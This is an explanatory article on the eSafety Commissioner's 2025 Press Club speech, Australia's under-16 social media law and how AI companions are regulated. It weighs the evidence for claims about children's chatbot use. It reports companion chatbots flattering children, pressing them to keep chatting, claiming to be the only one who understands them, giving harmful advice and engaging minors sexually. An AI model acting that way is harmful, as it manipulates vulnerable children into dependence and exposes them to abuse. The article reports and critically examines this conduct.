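# Julie Inman Grant's 2025 National Press Club address on online harms and AI companions

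## What did Inman Grant tell the National Press Club?

On 24 June 2025 Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, spoke at the National Press Club in Canberra about online harms to children. Her main subject was a new law, due to take effect in less than six months, that sets a minimum age of 16 for accounts on certain social media platforms. She began with artificial intelligence, including a warning about AI companions, which are chatbots that companies market mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance, such as Character.AI and Replika. The transcript, Inman Grant's *Swimming between the digital flags*, is roughly 4,000 words long, of which about a seventh concern AI and about a twentieth concern AI companions.

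### The Commissioner and her office

Inman Grant became eSafety Commissioner in 2017. Her office, eSafety, is Australia's online safety regulator. *Online safety leader stares down abuse, death threats*, from the news agency AAP, calls it the first government body in the world with that task. Her speaker biography for the FWD50 conference lists early work in the US Congress and the non-profit sector, then 17 years at Microsoft, and policy and safety posts at Twitter and Adobe. She had last addressed the Press Club in 2018, as SBS noted in *Five takeaways from the eSafety Commissioner's National Press Club address*.

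Under the Online Safety Act 2021, eSafety handles complaints from individuals, for instance about the cyberbullying of a child or the abuse of an adult. The threshold for adults is high, and the Department of Infrastructure's *Current legislation* page gives it as "serious harm". eSafety also regulates whole services through legally enforceable industry codes and standards. Industry drafts the codes and eSafety registers them. Where a draft code falls short, eSafety writes a standard itself.

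In eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), briefing notes for parliamentary hearings in February 2026 list the available tools: formal warnings, infringement notices, enforceable undertakings, injunctions and court-ordered penalties. The Commissioner cannot ban a service. She can ask the Federal Court for an order that keeps it from Australians, but only if the service has twice breached a civil penalty provision and poses a significant risk to community safety.

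### The minimum-age law

Parliament passed the minimum-age law in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Section 63D requires the provider of an "age-restricted social media platform" to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). Children who get accounts anyway face no penalty, nor do parents who help them.

The maximum penalty is 30,000 penalty units, the units in which Australian law sets fines. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) valued that at $9.9 million, or $49.5 million for a company, which can be fined five times as much. Inman Grant used the company figure in her speech. The value of a unit has since risen, so the company maximum of 150,000 units was worth $54.6 million in 2026, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*. That year, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced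 a plan to double the maximum to $99 million (*Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*).

On the day of the speech, nobody yet knew which platforms the law would cover. The Communications Minister, Anika Wells, had to make rules on this, and the law required her to seek the Commissioner's advice first. eSafety later said that she requested the advice on 12 June, received it on 19 June and published it on 23 June, the day before the address. The Commissioner advised against the exemption that the government had promised YouTube. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance update* (2026) lists the ten platforms the regulator concentrated on in the first three months of the law's operation: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

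### The opening: companions and nudify apps

Earlier in the address, Inman Grant recalled that in February 2025 eSafety had issued its first Online Safety Advisory, a public warning about an emerging risk. She said eSafety issued it because it was concerned about how rapidly AI companions were captivating children as young as 10. Some children, she said, were spending up to five hours a day talking to sexualised chatbots. Schools had also told eSafety that companions had directed these children to perform explicit and harmful sexual acts.

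In her wording, 10 is the age of the youngest children and five hours is the top of the range. She did not say how many children or schools were involved, name any product, or specify whether the "acts" were typed role-play or physical. Neither eSafety's advisory, *AI chatbots and companions*, nor its accompanying press release, *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development*, mentions the age of 10 or the five hours. Both use only the phrase "hours daily".

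eSafety's advisory also uses "AI companion" more broadly than everyday speech does, to cover any chatbot app designed to simulate a personal relationship, including tutors, fitness coaches and travel planners as well as apps sold as friends or romantic partners. More than 100 were available by early 2025. Some allow sexually explicit conversation, particularly for paying subscribers, and offer ready-made characters such as "the naughty classmate". Many are free, and they often have no way to enforce an age limit.

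After discussing AI companions, Inman Grant turned to "nudify" apps, which use generative AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. She said that making a credible pornographic deepfake in 2018 required hundreds of images, massive computing power and a high level of expertise, but that by 2025 the most common case involved a few pictures from social media and a free phone app. She said Australian schools faced at least one such crisis every week.

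Complaint figures are a partial check on that claim. eSafety received 25 reports of digitally altered intimate images in roughly the second half of 2024 and 55 in the same part of 2025, a rise from about one a week to about two. These figures don't confirm her claim as she put it, because they aren't limited to schools, but they don't refute it either, because a school may deal with an incident without telling the regulator.

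She blamed both problems on the way the industry builds its products. She called "safety by design" the exception in the industry. This is eSafety's term for building protections into a product from the start instead of adding them after harm has occurred. She said that very few platforms were created with children in mind, and that companies were chasing engagement and profit while user safety was "demoted, deprecated or dumped altogether".

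### The beach, and a "delay" in place of a ban

The title of the speech refers to the red and yellow flags that mark the patrolled stretch of an Australian beach. Inman Grant credited the country's record on water safety to regulation, education and community participation. Lifeguards patrol and parents watch, but children also learn to swim and to recognise a dangerous current, and everyone accepts that some risk of drowning remains. She wanted the same approach online, with the age limit as one way of planting the flags. She called teaching children how algorithms work and how to recognise deepfakes and manipulation "the closest thing we have to online swimming lessons".

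By comparing social media to the sea, she could defend a restriction while conceding that no restriction would be enough. The comparison fits less well with her complaint that companies had engineered social media to hold children's attention through streaks, constant notifications and endless scrolling, since nobody designed the sea to keep swimmers in the water. Later in the speech she addressed this by calling Big Tech an "extractive industry" and saying Australia was asking it to supply the lifejackets.

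Her objection to the word "ban" followed from her comparison with swimming lessons. She said the word misunderstood the law's purpose and that "social media delay" might be more accurate. Under-16s would get a reprieve from persuasive design, and adults would use the time to build children's skills so that they could join social media later with more confidence. She credited the idea to 36 Months, a campaign to raise the age of access from 13 to 16. She said the law would not create a national firewall and warned against expecting every child's account to vanish overnight.

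Describing the law as a delay has some merit. The law restricts accounts, not the rest of the internet, and SBS reported her saying that teachers could still show YouTube videos in class while logged out. In 2026, eSafety still gave "more time" to develop digital literacy and resilience as the law's purpose. But learning is not part of the law's formal object, which the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* quotes as being to reduce the risk of harm to under-16s from certain kinds of platform. For a 14-year-old who wants an Instagram account, a two-year delay and a ban until 16 have the same effect. The government did not keep to her term either, and Albanese and Wells wrote in 2026 of what had happened "since the ban began".

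### The survey of children aged 10 to 15

Inman Grant presented new research from her own office, eSafety, as evidence of harm. *Digital use and risk* draws on a nationally representative survey of 3,454 children aged 10 to 17 between December 2024 and February 2025, and analyses the answers of the 2,629 aged 10 to 15. Of these, 96% had used at least one social media platform.

About 7 in 10 children (71%) had encountered what eSafety calls content associated with harm, which includes misogynistic or hateful material, dangerous online challenges, videos of violent fights, and content that promotes disordered eating or suicide. Inman Grant said in the speech that children had most recently encountered 75% of this content on social media, but the figure is a share of children, not of content. According to eSafety's release on the report (2025), three quarters of the children who had seen such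 content said their latest encounter was on a social media service. They named YouTube most often, a result the company later disputed.

She was most troubled that one in seven children (14%) had experienced grooming-like behaviour, such as questions about their private parts or requests for nude images, from an adult or from another child at least four years older. For just over 60% of that group, the latest experience was on social media. Bullying was more evenly spread. She said the most recent incident was on social media for 36% of children who had been bullied, on messaging apps for another 36% and on gaming platforms for 26%, and concluded that this behaviour can move to wherever children are.

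None of the survey's headline findings concerns AI companions, so the survey doesn't directly support the warning at the start of the speech. Inman Grant also said her investigators had begun sending formal notices to Australians as young as 14 for rape and death threats against girls their own age. She said reports of sexual extortion from teenagers and young adults had risen by 1,300% in three years, and reports involving 13- to 15-year-olds by 60% in 18 months.

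### How companions create attachment

The longest passage on AI comes near the middle of the speech, after the survey. In it, Inman Grant argued that companies design companions so that children become attached to them. She said they do this through anthropomorphism, giving the chatbot human traits so that its replies read like a person's, and through "engineered sycophancy", a built-in tendency to agree with and flatter the user, which provides constant affirmation and creates a feeling of deep connection.

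According to eSafety's February advisory, the chatbot then adapts to what the user types, and its replies come to feel personal and realistic. The relationship has no boundaries and no consequences for breaking them. Heavy use can leave less time for other people or make their company seem difficult and unsatisfying, and the resulting loneliness may send the child back to the chatbot. eSafety hedged much of this with "may" and "can", and Inman Grant cited no study in the speech for her account of attachment. She referred to teenagers overseas who had died by suicide after quasi-romantic relationships with chatbots. She also cited a US wrongful-death suit in which she said the judge had rejected Character.AI's free-speech argument. She said Australia should likewise refuse to accept the release of companions without proper safeguards.

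She was blunter about nudify apps, saying "There is no positive use case for these kinds of apps". The victims were mostly girls. She said eSafety would publish plans that week to help schools handle deepfake incidents, and claimed a 98% success rate in getting reported image-based abuse, real or synthetic, taken down. In the 2026 briefing notes, eSafety recorded a lower rate, with 75% of 567 complaint notifications to online services about intimate images leading to removal. Pornography sites accounted for most of the failures.

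She also said that mandatory standards on the worst material, such as child sexual abuse material, would "take effect this week" and help eSafety to act against the providers of nudifying models. The standards had actually been in force since December 2024, but a grace period on enforcement ended in June 2025. On 2 September 2025 eSafety issued a formal warning under the standards to the provider of two nudify services, which together drew around 100,000 views a month from Australia. The provider then suspended certain services there. The standards also cover other unlawful material, such as pro-terror content, but they apply to fake nudes only when the images are sexual material involving children. If an app makes fake nudes of adults, eSafety can seek the removal of particular images but cannot use the standards against the system that makes them.

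### Enforcement, codes and questions

Inman Grant also presented AI as part of the remedy. A government trial of age assurance (any method of checking or estimating a user's age) had just released preliminary findings from 53 participants. Almost all the technologies in the trial used AI, which she called an "incredibly positive use case". She did not plan to prescribe a particular technology. She said platforms would probably need a "waterfall" of methods: signals from a user's behaviour, checks at sign-up, a simple way to report an underage account, and measures against workarounds such as VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Platforms would have to satisfy her that these steps were reasonable, and measure and report how well they worked.

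Since the age limit would not be a "silver bullet", she turned next to the industry codes. A second set was being prepared to limit children's access to pornography, violent content, and material on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. She announced she would register three, covering companies that host data for businesses, internet providers such as telcos, and search engines. She had asked industry for stronger commitments in the others, which covered app stores, device makers, social media, messaging and a broad range of other online services.

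She had also asked for changes to some of the codes to strengthen protections around AI companions and chatbots. The week before her 24 June address, industry had agreed to seek some of those changes. She would decide on the drafts by the end of July and write mandatory standards herself if they still fell short. Breaches of the codes or standards would carry the same maximum penalties as breaches of the minimum-age law.

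Journalists' questions afterwards were mostly about YouTube and the age limit. When asked about young people who depend on online communities, such as LGBTQI+ teenagers and those with disabilities, Inman Grant said she had raised the same concern while Parliament was considering the law, and that the draft rules exempted messaging and gaming services. Women's Agenda's *Julie Inman Grant says under-16s social media ban not designed to cut* also reports that she conceded no bill could be flawless when technology moves so much faster than legislation.

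Inman Grant mentioned AI when she explained why no platform should be exempted by name. She said the platforms were "all blurring" as they added functions in which harm could occur. Rintoul (2025), in *Australia's eSafety commissioner takes fight against harmful online behaviour*, paraphrased her examples as AI chatbots, short videos and comment threads. A service that looked low-risk when the minister made the rules could therefore become riskier with its next update. She pointed out that even WhatsApp now had channels and advertising.

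## How good is the evidence that children spend hours a day with AI companions?

The only document eSafety has produced to support the claim is a message it received a year before the speech, and the message describes high school students, not 10-year-olds. Inman Grant has also referred to reports from school nurses, but eSafety has published no record of them. The claim may be true of some children, but nobody has published a measurement of it, and the ages and hours have changed from one telling to the next.

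### How the claim changed

eSafety first made the claim more cautiously, in a February 2025 advisory that attributed it to "recent reports" and applied it only to "some children and young people". eSafety dropped both qualifications in the accompanying press release, which opened by stating that children were using chatbots for hours daily. Inman Grant added the age of 10 and the figure of five hours in her June speech.

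In September 2025 Inman Grant made a stronger version of the claim to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. She said schools were reporting that 10- and 11-year-olds were heavy users of AI companions, "most of them sexualised chatbots", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *‘Clear and present’ danger* (2025). In the same week her office, eSafety, published *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, in which she called the reports "anecdotal" and said the conversations were sexual "at times".

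Inman Grant was more specific about the origin at the SXSW Sydney conference in October. She said that eSafety had begun hearing from school nurses about a year earlier, according to Mi3's *‘It’s all about emotional manipulation … for monetisation’* (2025). The nurses were seeing children who believed they were in romantic or quasi-romantic relationships with chatbots and couldn't stop, she said. But the regulator gave Kaye, a Reuters journalist, a different minimum age that month. Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) gave the lower age again.

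| Date | Occasion | Youngest children | Time per day | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | eSafety's advisory | No age given | "Hours" | "Recent reports" |
| 24 June 2025 | Press Club speech | 10 | Up to 5 hours | Schools |
| 8 September 2025 | ABC interview | 10 and 11 | Up to 6 hours | Schools |
| September 2025 | eSafety's release on the codes | 10 | Up to 5 hours | "Anecdotal reports" |
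| October 2025 | SXSW Sydney | Fifth and sixth grade | 5 to 6 hours | School nurses |
| October 2025 | eSafety to Reuters | 13 | Up to 5 hours | Schools |
| March 2026 | eSafety, as reported by Reuters | 10 | Up to 6 hours | Not given |

New reports could explain why a figure rose over time, but they don't easily explain two different figures in the same week. The difference in age matters more than the extra hour, because a 13-year-old is usually in high school and meets the minimum age that many online services set, while a 10-year-old is in primary school.

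### The request for the source

On 9 September 2025, the day after the ABC interview, a member of the public used freedom of information law to ask eSafety for documents, emails "or other" material on the source of the six-hour version. eSafety (2025) replied on 10 November that staff in its communications branch and its education and prevention branch had searched the office's files, email and Teams messages and found one document.

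The source was an enquiry that eSafety (2024) received through its website on 27 June 2024. The sender, whose name and job eSafety blacked out, described first-hand reports at "multiple High Schools" of young people having sexual conversations with AI characters. Students, some as young as Year 7 (about 12 or 13), had reported using the websites, and students said they were addicted and used them for "4-5+ hours a day". The sender wanted advice on how to handle these disclosures and teach young people about the risks.

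The enquiry supports part of what Inman Grant said. It shows that someone had told eSafety about long, sexual conversations with chatbots well before the advisory, and that the reports came from more than one school. But it doesn't mention 10-year-olds, give the number of students involved, or identify the Year 7 students as the ones spending four or five hours. It also doesn't mention chatbots directing children to perform sexual acts, although she told the Press Club that schools had reported this. The version Kaye attributed to the regulator, with a youngest age of 13 and a maximum of five hours, matches the enquiry most closely.

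eSafety may have had another basis for the claim. The request concerned the September wording, not the June speech. The nurses' reports also appear to be separate from the enquiry, because Inman Grant dated them to around October 2024, four months after it, and they concerned primary school children. If the nurses made their reports by telephone or in a meeting, there may be no document to find.

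Outsiders therefore cannot check the nurses' reports. Inman Grant has not said how many nurses or children were involved, or how anyone estimated the hours. The students in the enquiry gave their own estimates, and nobody appears to have compared them with phone or app usage logs. Six hours on a school day is possible but would be extreme, because it would take up nearly all of a 10-year-old's time between the end of school and bedtime.

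According to openparliament.ca, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the leading provider of AI companions advertised an average of two hours per user per day. She described the users as mostly under 18. If the average is that high, some users probably reach five hours. But this is a company's advertised figure, reported second-hand, and it doesn't show how long Australian 10-year-olds spend with AI companions.

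### What the 2026 survey can show

The best Australian figures come from eSafety's own researchers. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They sorted chatbots by how companies market them. They counted Character.AI and Anima AI as AI companions, and ChatGPT and Gemini as AI assistants, which are general chatbots marketed mainly for tasks and information.

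Only 8% of the children had ever used a companion, and 4% had done so in the previous four weeks. Among those aged 10 to 12, 6% had ever used one. By contrast, 78% of all the children had used an assistant, and 70% had used ChatGPT. eSafety said in its August 2026 release on the survey, *From homework to heartache*, that "relatively few children" reported using dedicated companions.

Companion use was 17% among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, compared with 7% among children without a disability. It was 27% among teenagers the researchers classed as sexually diverse, including those still working out their sexuality, compared with 8% among their straight peers. The mental health group had only 150 members and the sexually diverse group 96, so the 17% and 27% each represent roughly 26 children. The differences were statistically significant, but the exact percentages are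 uncertain.

These figures neither confirm nor refute the hours-a-day claim, mainly because eSafety asked children how often they used chatbots, not for how long. A child who had one five-hour conversation every evening could have given the same answer, "about once or twice a day", as a child who checked one spelling a day. The question also covered assistants and companions together. One in five users of either, or 16% of all the children surveyed, used them at least daily, but most of that use may have been of ChatGPT.

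The sample was also too small to measure extreme use among the youngest children. It included 754 children aged 10 to 12, of whom 6%, or about 45, had ever tried a companion. If one in 20 of those users spent five hours a day chatting, the survey would have included about two such children, and it could easily have included none. Nationally, 6% of children that age would be nearly 60,000. A few dozen very heavy users among them would be enough to prompt worrying reports from schools, but a survey of this size would be unlikely to include any of them.

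The sexual part of the claim is even harder to check for 10-year-olds, because the researchers asked only teenagers whether they had flirted with a chatbot, had a romantic relationship with one or chatted with one about kissing or sex. Among teenagers who had used either kind of tool, 7% had used one for flirting, romance or dating.

The way eSafety recruited the children adds further uncertainty. It reached them through their parents, who belonged to a commercial online panel of people who had volunteered to take surveys. The researchers used quotas and weighting to match the population in age, gender, location and several other respects, but this cannot correct for every difference between families who join panels and those who don't. Some children may also have hidden their use of companions. Only 43% of parents whose child reported using a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for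 assistants.

The timing probably lowered the figure for recent use as well. Character.AI was the most popular companion in the survey, and in June 2025 it reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users of all ages in Australia (eSafety, 2025). By January 2026 the company had barred under-18s from open-ended chat (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The children answered the survey after that restriction, so more of them may have been using companions when Inman Grant gave her speech.

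### What counts as a companion

The results depend heavily on whether researchers define a companion by its marketing or by its use. Half of the children who had used an assistant had done so for a personal or social reason, such as seeking health advice, discussing their feelings or just chatting. These children made up about 39% of all those surveyed, nearly five times the share who had used a product sold as a companion.

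This broader measure has a problem too, because it counts a child who once asked ChatGPT about a sore knee. About 28% of assistant users, or about 22% of all children, reported social uses such as hanging out, role play and flirting. Companion users were more likely to report social uses (43%) but less likely to have sought personal advice (28%, compared with 46% of assistant users).

The regulator has also changed its definition of "AI companion". Its February 2025 advisory used the term more broadly than its 2026 survey, which limited it to products sold mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance. A teacher or nurse who reports that a child is "on AI companions" for hours may be using either definition, or may be describing ChatGPT. At SXSW, Inman Grant referred to time spent on "AI companions and chatbots", in Mi3's paraphrase.

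Of the children in the survey who had talked to ChatGPT about personal matters, 9% had done so from the start, about a third had begun after using it a few times, and another third only after using it many times. This looks more gradual than the rapid captivation that Inman Grant described, but too few children answered the question about companions for the researchers to analyse their answers.

### The Character.AI lawsuit

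Inman Grant relied on deaths overseas and a US lawsuit as evidence of serious harm. Megan Garcia brought the suit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI for ten months, mainly to talk to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months and wrote that he had fallen in love with one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder.

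The ruling on the company's free-speech argument was narrower than Inman Grant's account suggested. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), was deciding whether to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the order did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

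The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's output as speech. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots with characters in video games, which US law protects, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as expression. Inman Grant was right that the argument had failed, though The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) describes it as failing "at least for now".

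She didn't mention another part of the order that was closer to her own argument about design. The judge allowed product liability claims over alleged defects in the app itself, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. Garcia's complaints included the lack of age checks and the human mannerisms built into the characters, such as stuttering to convey nervousness. A court could therefore consider whether the design was dangerous without first deciding whether every reply was protected speech.

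In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and similar suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case, JURIST reported. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The case ended without a trial or a ruling on what caused Setzer's death or whether a chatbot's output is speech.

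There is little evidence of comparable harm in Australia. Reuters wrote in March 2026 that no chatbot-linked violence or self-harm had yet been reported there. At SXSW, Inman Grant had mentioned a girl in New South Wales whom a chatbot had "convinced" to engage in harmful sexual behaviour. Her statement to the Press Club about sexual acts may have been based on this kind of incident, but she didn't give enough detail for anyone to check.

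### Harmful conversations and emotional dependence

Less extreme problems are easier to document. In eSafety's survey, 20% of children who had used an assistant or companion reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common type was controlling behaviour, at 13%. Chatbots had tried to keep 8% of users talking when they wanted to stop, suggested to 5% that the chatbot was the only one who understood them, and given 6% harmful advice. Among teenage users, 7% had received nude or sexual images or had a sexual interaction with a chatbot, though the researchers don't know how many had requested this.

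These figures support Inman Grant's concern about manipulative design, but they aren't specific to companions. About 300 children reported a harmful interaction, while only about 156 in the survey had ever used a companion. Even if every companion user had reported one, around half of the 300 would have used only assistants.

Of the children who had used chatbots, 85% said one had at some point made them feel something positive, and 47% something negative. Children with a disability were more likely than others to say that a chatbot had made them feel liked, valued or accepted (51% against 44%), and also more likely to report negative feelings (54% against 45%). The feeling of acceptance may be a real benefit, or it may come from the constant affirmation that Inman Grant warned about, and the survey can't show which.

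Research on emotional dependence gives some support to the mechanism she described. Herbert and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, as evidence that flattering replies may please users in the short term but undermine their wellbeing later. This evidence doesn't show how often companions have this effect on children.

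The link between companions and loneliness is harder to interpret. *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, says heavy companion users often report poorer wellbeing and weaker social connections. But lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots. In a 2026 US study of children aged 9 to 17 by O'Neil and colleagues, which Herbert and colleagues also summarise, users who were lonely or found it hard to make friends were especially likely to confide in AI. About one in ten users sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people did. Researchers would need to follow the same children over time to learn whether chatbots deepen loneliness, relieve it or do both.

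## How did she connect AI companions to the under-16 social media law?

Inman Grant argued that social media and AI companions endanger children for much the same reason: companies design both to hold their attention. But the minimum-age law almost certainly doesn't cover companions, so in the speech she relied on industry codes to deal with them. The codes restrict sexual, self-harm and similar material. They don't directly address the emotional attachment she also objected to, which the House of Representatives first voted to regulate in October 2026.

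### Why the age limit doesn't cover companions

The law applies to a service only if its sole purpose, or a significant purpose, is to enable online social interaction between two or more users. The service must also let users interact with each other and post material. When a child talks to an AI companion, the child is the only user because the companion is software, even if the conversation feels social.

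Inman Grant had reached a similar view five days before the speech, writing in a footnote to eSafety's *Advice to the Minister for Communications* (2025) that standalone companion and chatbot services "likely fall outside" the definition, although they "may pose significant risks of harm".

However, if a chatbot is built into a social media platform and works only for logged-in users, a child who loses the account also loses the chatbot. A companion app could also come under the law if it added enough social features. Chai, for example, had a public feed where users could discover characters, but this would probably not be enough unless contact between users had become a significant purpose of the app.

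Option 3 of the advice, which concerned exemptions, also mentioned chatbots. The draft rules exempted services according to their purpose, such as messaging or gaming. Under option 3, a service with high-risk features would have kept its exemption only if it had effective safeguards, switched on by default for every account. eSafety listed features associated with harm, including endless feeds, notifications and "emerging AI-driven tools and features", with chatbots as an example. A messaging app that added a chatbot might therefore have had to add safeguards or lose its exemption. The change would not have affected standalone companions, which needed no exemption.

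Inman Grant suggested guidance and monitoring for the time being, rather than pressing the minister to adopt option 3 immediately, because the evidence on safeguards was still developing and companies might replace a listed feature with another that had the same effect. She said a digital duty of care, a general legal obligation on online services to prevent foreseeable harm to users, could address harmful design later. The footnote on companions also mentioned broader reform of the Online Safety Act as a possible way to protect children who used them.

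### How far the same argument applies

In the speech, Inman Grant said she wanted "to create some friction in a system" where children had faced almost none. She also wanted to move the burden of preventing harm from parents to companies. She applied both ideas to social media accounts and to chatbots, but they don't fit the two products equally well.

Her argument about design applies only partly to AI companions. Streaks and endless scrolling keep a child looking at material that mostly comes from other people, while a companion holds the child's attention with its own replies. Many of the social media harms she described, including bullying and grooming, also come from other people. Removing a child's account reduces contact with those people, but this reason for a restriction doesn't apply to a one-to-one chatbot.

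The case for holding companies responsible is stronger for AI companions than for social media. A social media company can argue that its users wrote the harmful posts, but a companion company chooses the AI model and runs the software that produces each reply. Some companion companies use models that others have trained, and users may design the characters. But eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* points out that the company can still filter what users type and what the model produces.

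Inman Grant's argument about parents barely applies to AI companions. She said parents struggled to refuse their children social media because they feared the children would be left out. A common age limit eases that problem, because a child misses less if classmates are off social media too. A child without a companion app isn't usually cut off from friends in the same way, so the case for restricting companions has to rest mainly on the product's risks.

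The "delay" framing also doesn't fit companions well. The social media delay ends at 16, but she named no age at which children would be ready for a sexualised chatbot. The codes protect children until they turn 18, so a 16-year-old may open an Instagram account, but a companion provider must still keep sexually explicit chat away from them.

### What the codes require

At the Press Club, Inman Grant promised that the second set of codes would "force providers of these AI chatbots to protect children from sexualised content". She had already asked industry to strengthen the drafts, and in September 2025 she registered six more codes, as Cyber Daily reported. Most of the codes, including the rules for AI chatbots, took effect on 9 March 2026. App stores had until 9 September to assess their risks and work out their obligations.

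In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compared the Australian rules for chatbots with laws in New York and California and with OpenAI's own policies. The relevant Australian code covers "designated internet services", a broad category that also includes pornography sites and file-hosting services. A provider of generative AI must first assess the risk that its system will produce restricted material, such as explicit sexual content, self-harm material or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages, control access and monitor how well those measures work. If the risk is medium, it can either check ages or reduce the chance of harmful output.

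The code also applies to sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites must enforce terms requiring customers to follow Australian law, provide a way to complain, and report to eSafety on their compliance. This gives the regulator some influence over small companion apps through the larger companies that supply their models. According to eSafety, companion services must also provide appropriate crisis and mental health information.

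A company can therefore comply by removing the restricted material and keeping its young users. A chatbot that never discusses sex or self-harm could still flatter a 10-year-old for five hours a day and encourage the child to keep chatting. Fraser and colleagues call the existing controls "locks and blocks", meaning age checks that keep children out and filters that stop harmful output. They consider Australia's controls strong, and its accountability measures very strong, but they want the country to do more about unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots.

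The alternatives that Fraser and colleagues examined also have weaknesses. New York requires companion providers to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Fraser and colleagues consider the reminders worthwhile and cheap to provide but insufficient, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is software. OpenAI's policies for ChatGPT go further by addressing emotional reliance, but the company sets them itself and no regulator can enforce them.

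### The notices to four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI transparency notices, which legally require them to report how they meet the government's safety expectations. The notices don't order the companies to change their products, but a company that failed to answer could face penalties of up to $825,000 a day, according to eSafety.

The questions covered July to September 2025, before the new codes applied, and eSafety published the findings in March 2026. None of the four services had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, users declaring their own age, or both. Three didn't direct users to support when they typed about self-harm, and one of these, Chub AI, didn't try to detect it.

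| Company | Referred users to help for self-harm | Trust and safety staff | Change reported by eSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | 37 | Introduced age assurance and removed chat for under-18s in early 2026 |
| Chai | No | 6.5, including part-time work by engineers | Ended free access to chat in Australia |
| Chub AI | No | None | Withdrew from Australia |
| Nomi | No | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | Promised further age assurance |

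Chai took no action against users it found to be under its own minimum age. Before Chub AI withdrew, Australians who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN".

Character.AI's change probably affected the most children, because it was the most popular companion in eSafety's survey. Its under-18 version already had stricter filters and notified users after an hour on the service, but without reliable age checks, a child could claim to be an adult. The company was also facing lawsuits from American families at the time, so eSafety's notice wasn't the only pressure on it.

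The other changes are harder to attribute to the notices. eSafety said Chub AI's withdrawal followed the notice process, but its detailed findings date the withdrawal to 1 October 2025, about two weeks before the notices went out. Earlier contact with the regulator or the upcoming codes may have prompted it. Nomi had only promised a change. Chai told eSafety that it was not providing free access in Australia "as of March 8th, 2026", the day before most of the codes took effect. A subscription may deter children who can't pay, but payment doesn't prove a user's age.

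eSafety did ask some questions relevant to attachment, such as whether companies told users that they were talking to AI and how long they had been doing so. Only Character.AI reported telling young users how long they had spent. Most of the questions and findings, however, concerned sexual material, self-harm and child abuse material. Inman Grant still described the problem more broadly when she released the findings, saying companions were "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds" with sycophantic and often sexually explicit conversations.

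### Calls to extend the age limit

By June 2026, some campaigners wanted the age limit to cover chatbots too. Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026) describes a campaign in which Chaney, an independent MP, played a central part. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned in the piece that a companion can act like a mirror, agreeing with a user until the conversation becomes "more and more delusional". One young user, Mia Anastasia, said she knew her chatbot wasn't human but believed it could understand someone deeply.

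To extend the age limit to chatbots, Parliament would have had to change the two-user test and decide which chatbots to include. Restricting only products marketed as companions would miss children who confide in ChatGPT, while restricting every chatbot would also take away AI assistants, which far more children use, often for schoolwork.

The existing age limit was also proving hard to enforce. On 29 June 2026 the government introduced a bill to strengthen enforcement, and the House of Representatives passed it on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* (2026). The bill would double the maximum fine and widen eSafety's powers to investigate. The Institute of Public Affairs, a think tank critical of the law, objected in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) that the wider powers would allow "regulatory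 fishing expeditions". Scamps (2026) said in *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill* that children who lie about their age end up on the adult version of a platform, without the protections meant for them.

### The amendment on emotional intimacy

In October 2026 Chaney proposed amending the digital duty of care bill to regulate how chatbots behave towards children instead of setting an age limit for their use. The government accepted the amendment, and the House passed the amended bill on 28 October. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the wording from a Guardian report. The amendment covers chatbot output or behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and leads a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships".

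Both conditions have to be met. A chatbot wouldn't be covered just for speaking affectionately, nor would one that a child relies on only for homework. The amendment requires services to protect children from this kind of behaviour. It doesn't prohibit children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes.

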